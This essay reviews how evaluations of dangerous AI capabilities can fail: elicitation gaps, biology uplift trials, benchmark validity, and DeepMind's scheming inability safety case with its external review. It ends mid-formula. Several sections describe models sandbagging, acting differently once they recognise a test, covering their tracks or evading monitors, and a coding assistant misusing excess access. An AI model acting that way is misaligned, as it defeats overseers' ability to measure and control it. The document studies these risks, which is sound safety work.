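Evaluators can't try every prompt, tool and method of further training that might elicit a capability, so a model that fails a test might still pass with a method they haven't tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. It describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new tools and prompts from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar finding by METR that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

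More recent models show smaller but still important gains from more computing alone. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how scores change when a model can process more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They also let models submit answers repeatedly.

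| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
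| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. None of these benchmarks measures help with a biological or chemical weapon. But if a virology test behaved like Humanity's Last Exam, a model that scored 55% on a typical budget might reach 67% on a larger one and cross McCaslin and colleagues' threshold, while a model that scored 30% would still be well below it. A narrow fail is also hard to trust because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a model might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. A score far below the threshold is stronger evidence, although an improvement as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would have overcome almost any margin.

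Evaluators can plot the score against the budget to see whether a larger budget would raise it. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it, and count growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase as weak. If a score rises from 40% to 42% when the budget doubles, it is growing by 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator shouldn't treat 42% as the model's limit. On a separate set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but other tools or prompts might still raise the score.

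A budget that was large enough for last year's model may also be too small for this year's. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A developer that keeps the budget fixed to make its results comparable could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

The right kind of elicitation also depends on the hazard. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. Someone attacking a computer system can often see immediately whether an exploit worked, so a cybersecurity test should probably give models that information. A person growing a virus may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong, so a biological test that immediately told the model whether its advice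 was right would give it help it wouldn't have in a laboratory.

Counting the best of many answers can be too generous for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting any correct answer is a sensible precaution when ruling out a capability, but to conclude that a model has the capability, the evaluator also needs to show that the user could tell which answer to follow.

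Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that malicious people could elicit. They think evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, though perhaps not more than states. Evaluators may have access to versions of the model without safety training, and may be able to train a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose much of this advantage if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

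Stelling and colleagues apply a similar standard to developers' safety policies by asking whether elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. They gave one policy 75% for linking elicitation to attackers' efforts and listing techniques such as further training and using several agents. The policy lost marks partly because it did not specify what resources the developer expected attackers to have, so nobody can tell whether the developer's efforts were sufficient.

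Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a model's failure on a test is not strong evidence of inability seems too broad when the concern is misuse by amateurs. If specialists spend months trying to improve a model's score and it stays at 30%, a beginner with an ordinary subscription is unlikely to do much better. Their claim is more persuasive for models that might act on their own, because such a model could use abilities that no evaluator had managed to bring out.

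### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To do this strategically, it would have to recognise the test, see some advantage in failing, and give answers that looked like honest mistakes.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gave Gemini models opportunities for sabotage in simulated scenarios and found that they sometimes correctly identified a scenario as an evaluation. When they did, they usually behaved more safely, although recognising the test sometimes led them to misbehave. This shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. It does not show that any Gemini model concealed an ability, because the scenarios measured the models' inclinations rather than their abilities.

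Sandbagging could undermine a conclusion more than ordinary measurement error does, because the models best able to do it are probably also the most capable. In the example of 100 models, if the 19 capable models that normally pass all failed deliberately, all 20 capable models would be among the 68 that failed. A model that failed would then have a 29% chance of being capable, instead of 2%.

One proposed remedy is to train the model on correct answers, which should make hidden abilities show up in its score. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply suitable training data, but not for abilities beyond those of humans or for unfamiliar kinds of attack. An evaluator could use the method on a virology benchmark, because experts already know the answers. The training might teach the model some virology, but a low score afterwards would be stronger evidence that it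 lacked the capability.

Refusals can look like inability. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active during the test and how they adjusted elicitation to deal with them. If a model declined most of the questions, its low score is evidence about its safeguards, which an attacker may find a way around.

### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents a safety case that uses low scores to rule out *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the paper, a model that fails the tests is "almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm via scheming".

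In this argument, a model needs two capabilities to cause severe harm. The first is basic situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and to act on that knowledge. The second is stealth, the ability to get around human oversight, at about the level of the top 5% of people. If both are necessary, showing that a model lacks either one is enough to show that it can't cause severe harm. The researchers proposed eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth.

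*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 trials on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests. If the trials were independent, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the model's success rate on each of those eight tests at about 6%. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a test in which it had to give itself access to more tools. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. The report concludes that the model was not competent enough in either area to reach the level of concern.

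*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case. The reviewers first question whether stealth and situational awareness are both necessary. In one of their scenarios, an AI coding assistant causes harm without needing either capability. An engineer gives the assistant too much access, and it changes the settings of a cloud service. A human reviewer misses the danger, and the service fails for customers such as hospitals and airlines.

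DeepMind could answer that this is an accident and not scheming. That would protect the claim in the paper's abstract, but the paper's diagram includes the broader claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Barrett and colleagues also object that, even for scheming, a prompt may contain the information that a model would otherwise need situational awareness to discover. They recommend showing that a model lacks both capabilities, so that the argument still holds if scheming turns out not to require one of them.

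Barrett and colleagues also found the tests narrower and less independent than you would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to notice that it has to change a configuration file, so the researchers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each independent failure halves the odds that a model has the capability, and the odds start at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), eleven failures would bring them down to 1 to 8,192. Three would bring them down only to 1 to 32, or about a 3% chance.

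A model might also fail these tests because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. The tests mostly last a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over time. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. In those two, a model had to cover its tracks or evade a monitoring system. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do what the tests measure, but only weak evidence that it lacks the capabilities that would matter in real use.

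They develop this criticism into a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the safety case has not established its conclusion. It doesn't try to show that severe harm will occur. It makes six objections and treats any one as enough if it is strong:

- The model may have sandbagged.
- The situational awareness tests cover too little.
- The stealth evidence is weaker than the number of tests implies.
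- Testing a model without understanding its internal workings can't provide enough assurance.
- The tests observe actions and can't show whether a model was aware but chose not to act.
- DeepMind never argues that behavioural tests are a sufficient kind of evidence for such a claim.

The sandbagging objection is a particular problem for DeepMind's argument, which risks becoming circular. A model would need some situational awareness to recognise a test and some stealth to fail it convincingly. DeepMind uses the low scores to show that the model lacks these abilities, but it can fully trust the scores only if the model does lack them. Evidence from outside the tests, such as results from further training or from examining the model's internal workings, could help to resolve this problem.

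The objection about assurance is much broader, because it applies to every attempt to rule out severe harm with tests alone. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically want the probability of a severe failure to be around one in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, which no benchmark could provide. The six objections in the counter-case are also not fully independent. Those about sandbagging and hidden awareness both depend on a model choosing not to act, and two others question behavioural testing in general.

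DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply. Its researchers had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including sandbagging, poor elicitation and the possibility that the tests were too hard or too specific. If a test requires more skill than causing the harm does, a model that could cause the harm may still fail the test, so a low score does not rule out the dangerous capability.

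The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced Google DeepMind's decision to deploy Gemini 2.5. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. The company's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, ten days before the review. That version includes a "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level", so the company was still tracking the two capabilities whose necessity the reviewers dispute.

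## Comparing benchmark scores with performance outside the test

In the example of 100 models, 19 of the 20 capable ones passed the benchmark and 48 of the 80 others failed it. Nobody has such figures for a real test of biological capability. To get them, evaluators would need a *criterion study*, which compares models' benchmark scores with an outcome that researchers observe outside the test.

### What a criterion study needs

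Suppose the outcome is whether beginners complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help. The researchers first decide how much the completion rate has to rise for a model to count as capable, then run a trial of each model and label it capable or incapable. Whoever assigns the labels shouldn't know the benchmark scores, because a high score could influence a borderline decision. The researchers also need to set the benchmark's pass mark before they see the trial outcomes. If they choose the pass mark that best fits those outcomes, the benchmark will look more accurate than it will be on new models.

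A perfect match on a few models is weak evidence that a benchmark would classify other models correctly. If it classifies n out of n independent models correctly, the 95% lower bound on the share of all models it would classify correctly is 0.05^(1/n), by the same calculation as for 60 wrong answers out of 60.

| Independent models, all classified correctly | 95% lower bound on the agreement rate |
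|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A benchmark that misclassifies 40% of models would still have an 8% chance of classifying five out of five correctly. If a benchmark classifies 20 out of 20 models correctly, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is 86%. With two mistakes, the bound falls to 72%.

The agreement rate can hide a large error in one direction. Suppose that 18 of the 20 models are incapable and two are capable, and the benchmark classifies all of them correctly. The lower bound on accuracy is 85% for incapable models but only 22% for capable ones, so the benchmark might miss up to 78% of capable models, the ones that matter most. With ten models of each kind, all classified correctly, both bounds are 74%, and raising them to 95% takes 59 of each. A criterion study should therefore report the two error rates separately, with an interval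 for each. It should also include models close to the threshold, since almost any test can tell a very weak model from a very strong one.

These figures hold only if the models are independent cases, which they rarely are. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are versions of the same model with further training. If 20 models come from four families of five, and models in the same family always give the same result, the study has four independent cases and the bound falls from 86% to 47%. If the correlation within families is 0.5, the correction for groups of related questions gives about 6.7 independent cases and a bound of 64%.

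### Models, experts and novices on the same virology test

No one has done a study like this for biology, but there are results for several steps between a benchmark score and laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test is the best place to start because researchers have given it to models, experts and novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study, OpenAI's o3 (released in 2025), scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%.

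Both scores look low because the test is strict. Each question comes with a list of four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. Someone guessing at random on a list of five would be right about 3% of the time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

More recent models score higher, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports 55% to 61% for the latest. It also lists 322 questions in the test, whereas Beam's developers counted 279, so two published scores may come from different sets of questions.

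*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

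Novices scored 27.7% on the virology test with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on a related test about pathogens that infect humans, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than experts on one about molecular biology. Across all eight sets of tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios, not ratios of accuracy.

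The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Zhang and colleagues think the novices were too reluctant to rely on the models, although most checked the answers and about half were unsure what to do when different models disagreed. A benchmark that tests a model alone doesn't measure this drop in performance.

Models made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Everyone had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. An accidental omission from the instructions and some model refusals also affected the scores. Still, the result suggests that measured uplift depends heavily on the resources available to people without a model.

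### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use both language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. No newer randomised laboratory trial appears to have been published by November 2026.

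Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two pieces of circular DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The fifth task was to measure RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

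Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

| Outcome | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test, experts compared with o3 alone | 22.1% | 43.8% |
| Virology test, novices | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory, novices | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks, novices | 6.6% | 5.2% |

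Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few completions, one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people with models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate for the group without models.

The rest of the data is more favourable to the models. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest reduction or more than a doubling. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates,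 so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

The figure of 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities and Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so together they do not show that uplift is three times as large on a computer. For growing cells, the same laboratory data give 1.25 as a ratio of probabilities and about 1.8 as a ratio of odds. The studies also had different participants, tasks and comparison groups. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly.

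### What the contrast says about the benchmark

Hong and colleagues chose their language models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. At least one, o3, scored roughly twice as high as the experts. If an evaluator sets the pass mark at the experts' score and defines the dangerous capability as making novices much more likely to complete the core sequence, the trial is evidence that a model can pass the test without having the capability.

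The strength of that evidence depends on what "much more likely" means. A standard calculation gives a range for the completion rate with models, from ten percentage points lower than without them to seven points higher. Before the trial, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted an increase from 12% to 27%. The result is hard to reconcile with an effect that large, at least for these people and these models over eight weeks, but it is quite consistent with an increase from 6% to 10%, which could matter a great deal if many people attempted the harm.

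The trial can't provide an error rate for the benchmark. Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two new ones came out during the trial. The outcome therefore reflects the whole set of models and would count as one case in a criterion study. No group used models that score badly on virology questions. Such models might have been even less help, in which case the benchmark would still rank models usefully. Without low-scoring models, the trial also can't show whether failing the benchmark reliably indicates that a model lacks the capability, which is the more important question for a test that developers use to rule a capability out.

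Virology troubleshooting questions may not test some of the skills that participants struggled with. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found that the language models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

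*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, follows the 77 people with models through the DNA task. Sixty of them requested materials. The original study counted 56 of these as having asked for the right ones, but many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the correct pieces in their last attempt. Four of those 33 used the wrong method, and twelve people succeeded at the task.

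The original count was 12 successes among 56 people who had the right materials, or 21%. The new count is 12 of 29, or 41%. If the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a 41% chance of success, better advice would have produced about 13 more successes, roughly doubling the total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

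Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. This seems plausible, particularly for the DNA task, but better advice would help only people who can carry it out. Even on the new count, 17 of the 29 who had chosen correctly didn't succeed.

The computer-based study included a similar task, ABC-Bench's fragment design problems, on which Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. In the laboratory trial, close to half of the people who requested materials used the wrong pieces. The laboratory participants had other work to do and most had probably never written a program, whereas everyone who attempted ABC-Bench could program. A high score by a programmer using a model may therefore be weak evidence of what a beginner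 could do with the same model.

### Tacit knowledge and facilities

People disagree about which outcome a criterion study should use, largely because they disagree about what stops novices. Some emphasise *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and trained senses. If so, a written plan is a poor criterion, because a novice with flawless instructions from a model could still fail to keep the cells alive.

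Others think this barrier is overstated. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that takes this view and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially bought DNA. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but the dispute is about whether a novice could follow it.

Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a mentor, because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of people with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone else can replace some of what a mentor teaches. The results count against the idea that novices can't acquire such skills alone, but they also mean that a model may add little to what novices could learn from a video. The later tasks were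 much harder, and very few people completed all three.

Even a skilled person needs access to a laboratory. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn that success under these conditions wouldn't show that someone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

Whether a trial should supply facilities depends on the threat model. According to Chan and colleagues, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their expertise and by physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders may already have authorised access to what they need. A realistic trial of insiders can supply a laboratory but needs participants with some experience, while a realistic trial of people acting alone can use novices but should not supply a laboratory. Chan and colleagues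 recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting results for each kind of user.

Earlier studies evaluated plans. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 slightly but not significantly improved accuracy on tasks about creating biological threats. RAND likewise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without a model. Those models are now several generations old. Neither study tested how a planner would do at a laboratory bench, which is one reason Hong and colleagues ran their trial.

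### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence that AI increases biological risk. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other tests on a computer, uplift studies in laboratories, and incidents and near misses. SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, concedes that the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It defends benchmarks because they are cheap and repeatable, and because a low score can help rule out a capability if the elicitation was good.

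The argument that benchmarks cost less than trials is strong for repeat testing but weaker for development. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Evaluators can run a finished benchmark on each new model for much less, but he notes that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so benchmark developers have to keep paying for new ones.

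SecureBio proposes using a few good laboratory studies to find out which benchmarks to trust. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists look for *correlates of protection*, easily measured signs, such as antibody levels, that predict whether a vaccine will prevent illness. A "correlate of uplift" would be a benchmark score that predicts how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Researchers would search a trial's records for bad advice from a model and check whether a benchmark detects the same weakness. They could also compare the difference in uplift between two generations of models with the difference in their scores.

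Rodriguez and colleagues took a first step towards this in their work on the DNA task. They identified a specific mistake, showed that people acted on it, and found that newer models avoid it. A benchmark made of such mistakes would much more plausibly measure help for novices than one made of questions experts find hard.

Testing whether a plausible correlate of uplift actually predicts it would take a long time. The METR account suggests running a laboratory trial about every six months. If each trial produces a result for one model, or one group of models, it will take ten years to get 20 results and almost 30 to get 59. By then, nobody would still be using the models tested early on. Testing several models separately within each trial would be quicker, but 20 models with 77 people each and a shared comparison group would require about 1,600 participants. Evaluators will therefore have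 to rely for some time on explanations of why a benchmark should predict uplift, with only a few laboratory results to check them against.

### A trial can be wrong too

A laboratory trial is much closer to the harm than a set of written questions, but it is still a proxy. Its participants aren't trying to hurt anyone, the virus is harmless, and the result depends on choices such as how much time participants are given.

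Several of Active Site's choices could have made the models look less useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models and could work only during sessions. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, or obtain tools that others had built around it. However, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which limits this explanation.

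Other choices could have made the models look more useful. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, and simplified some tasks. They also ran the core tasks separately and supplied the packaging DNA for the virus, so participants didn't have to carry their own products from one stage to the next. According to the METR account, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

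SecureBio is more worried about underestimates. It warns that readers may conclude there is "no risk" from a trial that couldn't detect the risk because its settings were slightly wrong. It also thinks the first people to cause harm with a model's help will probably be those who could almost do it already. A trial with beginners would miss them. METR's author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

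A trial's result can also be wrong by chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the observed rate without models was 6.6%. At that rate, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

Errors in the trials used to check a benchmark can make a good benchmark look bad. Suppose that a benchmark classifies ten capable and ten incapable models perfectly, and that trials detect the capability in 36% of the capable models and wrongly report it in 5% of the others. The trials would agree with the benchmark on about 13 of the 20 models. A researcher who assumed the trials were always right would conclude that the benchmark misclassifies about a third of the models. A study that checks a benchmark against trials therefore has to estimate the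 errors in both.

### Cybersecurity

Evaluators of cyber capabilities can observe something closer to the outcome they care about. They can test a model on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into, moving from machine to machine to reach a target such as a database. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models this way. An evaluator can inspect the network to see whether the model reached the target, and no beginner has to learn a manual skill first.

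This makes a proper criterion study feasible. Evaluators can test each model on its own and repeat the attack many times, so they can estimate a success rate for each of 20 models without recruiting 1,600 people. They could then check whether scores on short cybersecurity questions predict how far the same models get on the range. The models would still be related to one another, but evaluators could include weak, middling and strong ones.

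A simulated network differs from a real one in ways that affect what a test result shows. If nobody is defending the network, a model can act conspicuously without being shut out, so its success shows only that it can attack a poorly defended network. If the simulation has a single layout, repeated runs give a precise success rate for that layout but little information about others. A model may also fail because its token budget is too small, as McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity results suggest. In 2026, several models under test reached real organisations' systems, so some of these skills do work outside a simulation. These incidents don't provide a success rate, because nobody sampled the targets or counted the attempts in a comparable way.

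## Why agreement among tested models does not prove coextension

Suppose a criterion study tested twenty models and found perfect agreement. Ten passed the benchmark and had the dangerous capability, and the other ten failed it and lacked the capability. This result would support an upper bound on how often the benchmark misclassifies models like those twenty, and the bound would be tighter if more of them were independent. But evaluators usually want to apply the result to models that developers haven't built yet, which may differ from all twenty in ways that matter.

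### Goodman's emeralds

In 1955, Nelson Goodman described the general problem with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colours for any emerald first examined after t. Examining more emeralds before t can't show which claim is true, because each one will fit both.

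Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions, a property he called *entrenchment*.

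Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the puzzle to AI benchmarks. In the virology case, each of the ten models that passed fits both "can troubleshoot laboratory work" and "can answer written questions of this type". The next model might fit only the second. Adding 500 more questions in the same style wouldn't reveal this, because a model with only the narrower ability could answer those too.

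Entrenchment is not much help here. Among people, good written answers may well be a sign of practical skill, partly because people who can explain why a virus culture failed have often grown viruses themselves. Language models learn mainly from text, so evaluators cannot assume that good written answers are the same sign of practical skill in models.

### How a new model could break the pattern

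A new model may have seen the benchmark's questions during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose the pass mark is 45%, and a model that knows enough to answer 30% of the questions also remembers the answers to a quarter of them. It will score about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 47.5% and pass, although the remembered answers make it no more useful to a novice. WMDP's questions are public, so models trained after their release could have seen them. The release date could therefore act like Goodman's t, and passing could be a reliable sign of capability only in models trained before it.

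Checking the twenty tested models for contamination doesn't show whether the next model is contaminated. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) makes a similar point about established psychological tests such as the Woodcock–Johnson IV. These tests may be valid for people, but a language model's training data may include the questions.

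A developer can also optimise a model for a benchmark without training it on the actual questions. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied this in programming in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model fixes reported problems in open-source software, and 46% of the tasks come from one project, Django. The researchers used Django's code to create three other kinds of task: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one. They then tested publicly released models that other developers had trained to resolve problems like those in SWE-bench.

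If that training had improved general programming ability, the models should have done better on other tasks from the same project. Shibaev and colleagues found limited gains or none, both on the Django tasks and on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. When they trained models on one Django task at a time, the models did not improve on the others.

The study used fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It also ran the Django tasks without the tools coding agents normally use, so it would have missed any improvement in tool use. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading general-purpose models, which improve on many benchmarks at once, provide better evidence of real progress. Still, their results show that a benchmark can stop tracking a broader ability once developers train for it.

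Agreement can also end when a developer builds a model with an unusual mix of abilities. Suppose the twenty tested models were all general-purpose chatbots that improved at virology, explanation and reading images at roughly the same pace. A small model trained mainly on laboratory photographs might recognise a contaminated culture and tell a novice what to do, yet fail a text-only virology test.

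There is some evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated across models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, this combination captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, the figure was 64%. Four models are too few to establish a change, and Krakauer calls the results preliminary. Many scores were also approaching 100% by then, which leaves little variation except noise and could weaken the correlations by itself.

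### General ability as a rival explanation

A benchmark and a dangerous capability may also agree because both rise with general ability. Suppose every model's general ability is rated from 0 to 100. Models above 45 pass the virology test, but only models above 55 can help a novice. If ten of the tested models are below 40 and the other ten are above 60, the test will classify all twenty correctly. But a model at 50 would pass without having the capability. A contest mathematics test with a suitable pass mark would have classified the twenty models just as well.

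General ability can produce a high correlation between virology scores and usefulness to novices. If virology scores correlate 0.9 with general ability, and usefulness correlates 0.8 with it, then scores and usefulness will correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 even if nothing else connects them. To find out whether the test measures anything specific to virology, evaluators would have to compare models of similar general ability and see whether those with higher virology scores help novices more.

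Several studies have found a strong general factor in models' scores. According to Krakauer, the one in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) explains about 66% of the variation across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explains 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. However, Krakauer warns that models aren't a random sample of test-takers. Developers design new models to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text, and optimise them for known benchmarks. A general factor may therefore arise partly because later models are better at almost everything.

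*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this pattern to criticize safety research. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variation. It then checked how closely that score matched the models' rankings on tests used to measure safety or alignment. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675, so MT-Bench was more closely related to general capability than capability benchmarks typically were to one another.

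MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.798 with the computing used in training. A developer could therefore raise the score by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this *safetywashing* and recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with general capability.

More capable models may well be more dangerous, so a test of dangerous capability can correlate highly with a general benchmark without being faulty. But such a test may add nothing to the general benchmark. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test with random scores would have one too.

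### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Psychologists' *latent factor models* treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the test, but they ignore model size. Computer scientists' *observational scaling laws* relate abilities to the scale of a model's training, but they extract those abilities with principal component analysis, which does not account for test-specific error.

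Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches:

fₖⱼ = wₖ log nⱼ + uₖⱼ

bᵢⱼ = Σₖ Lᵢₖ fₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ

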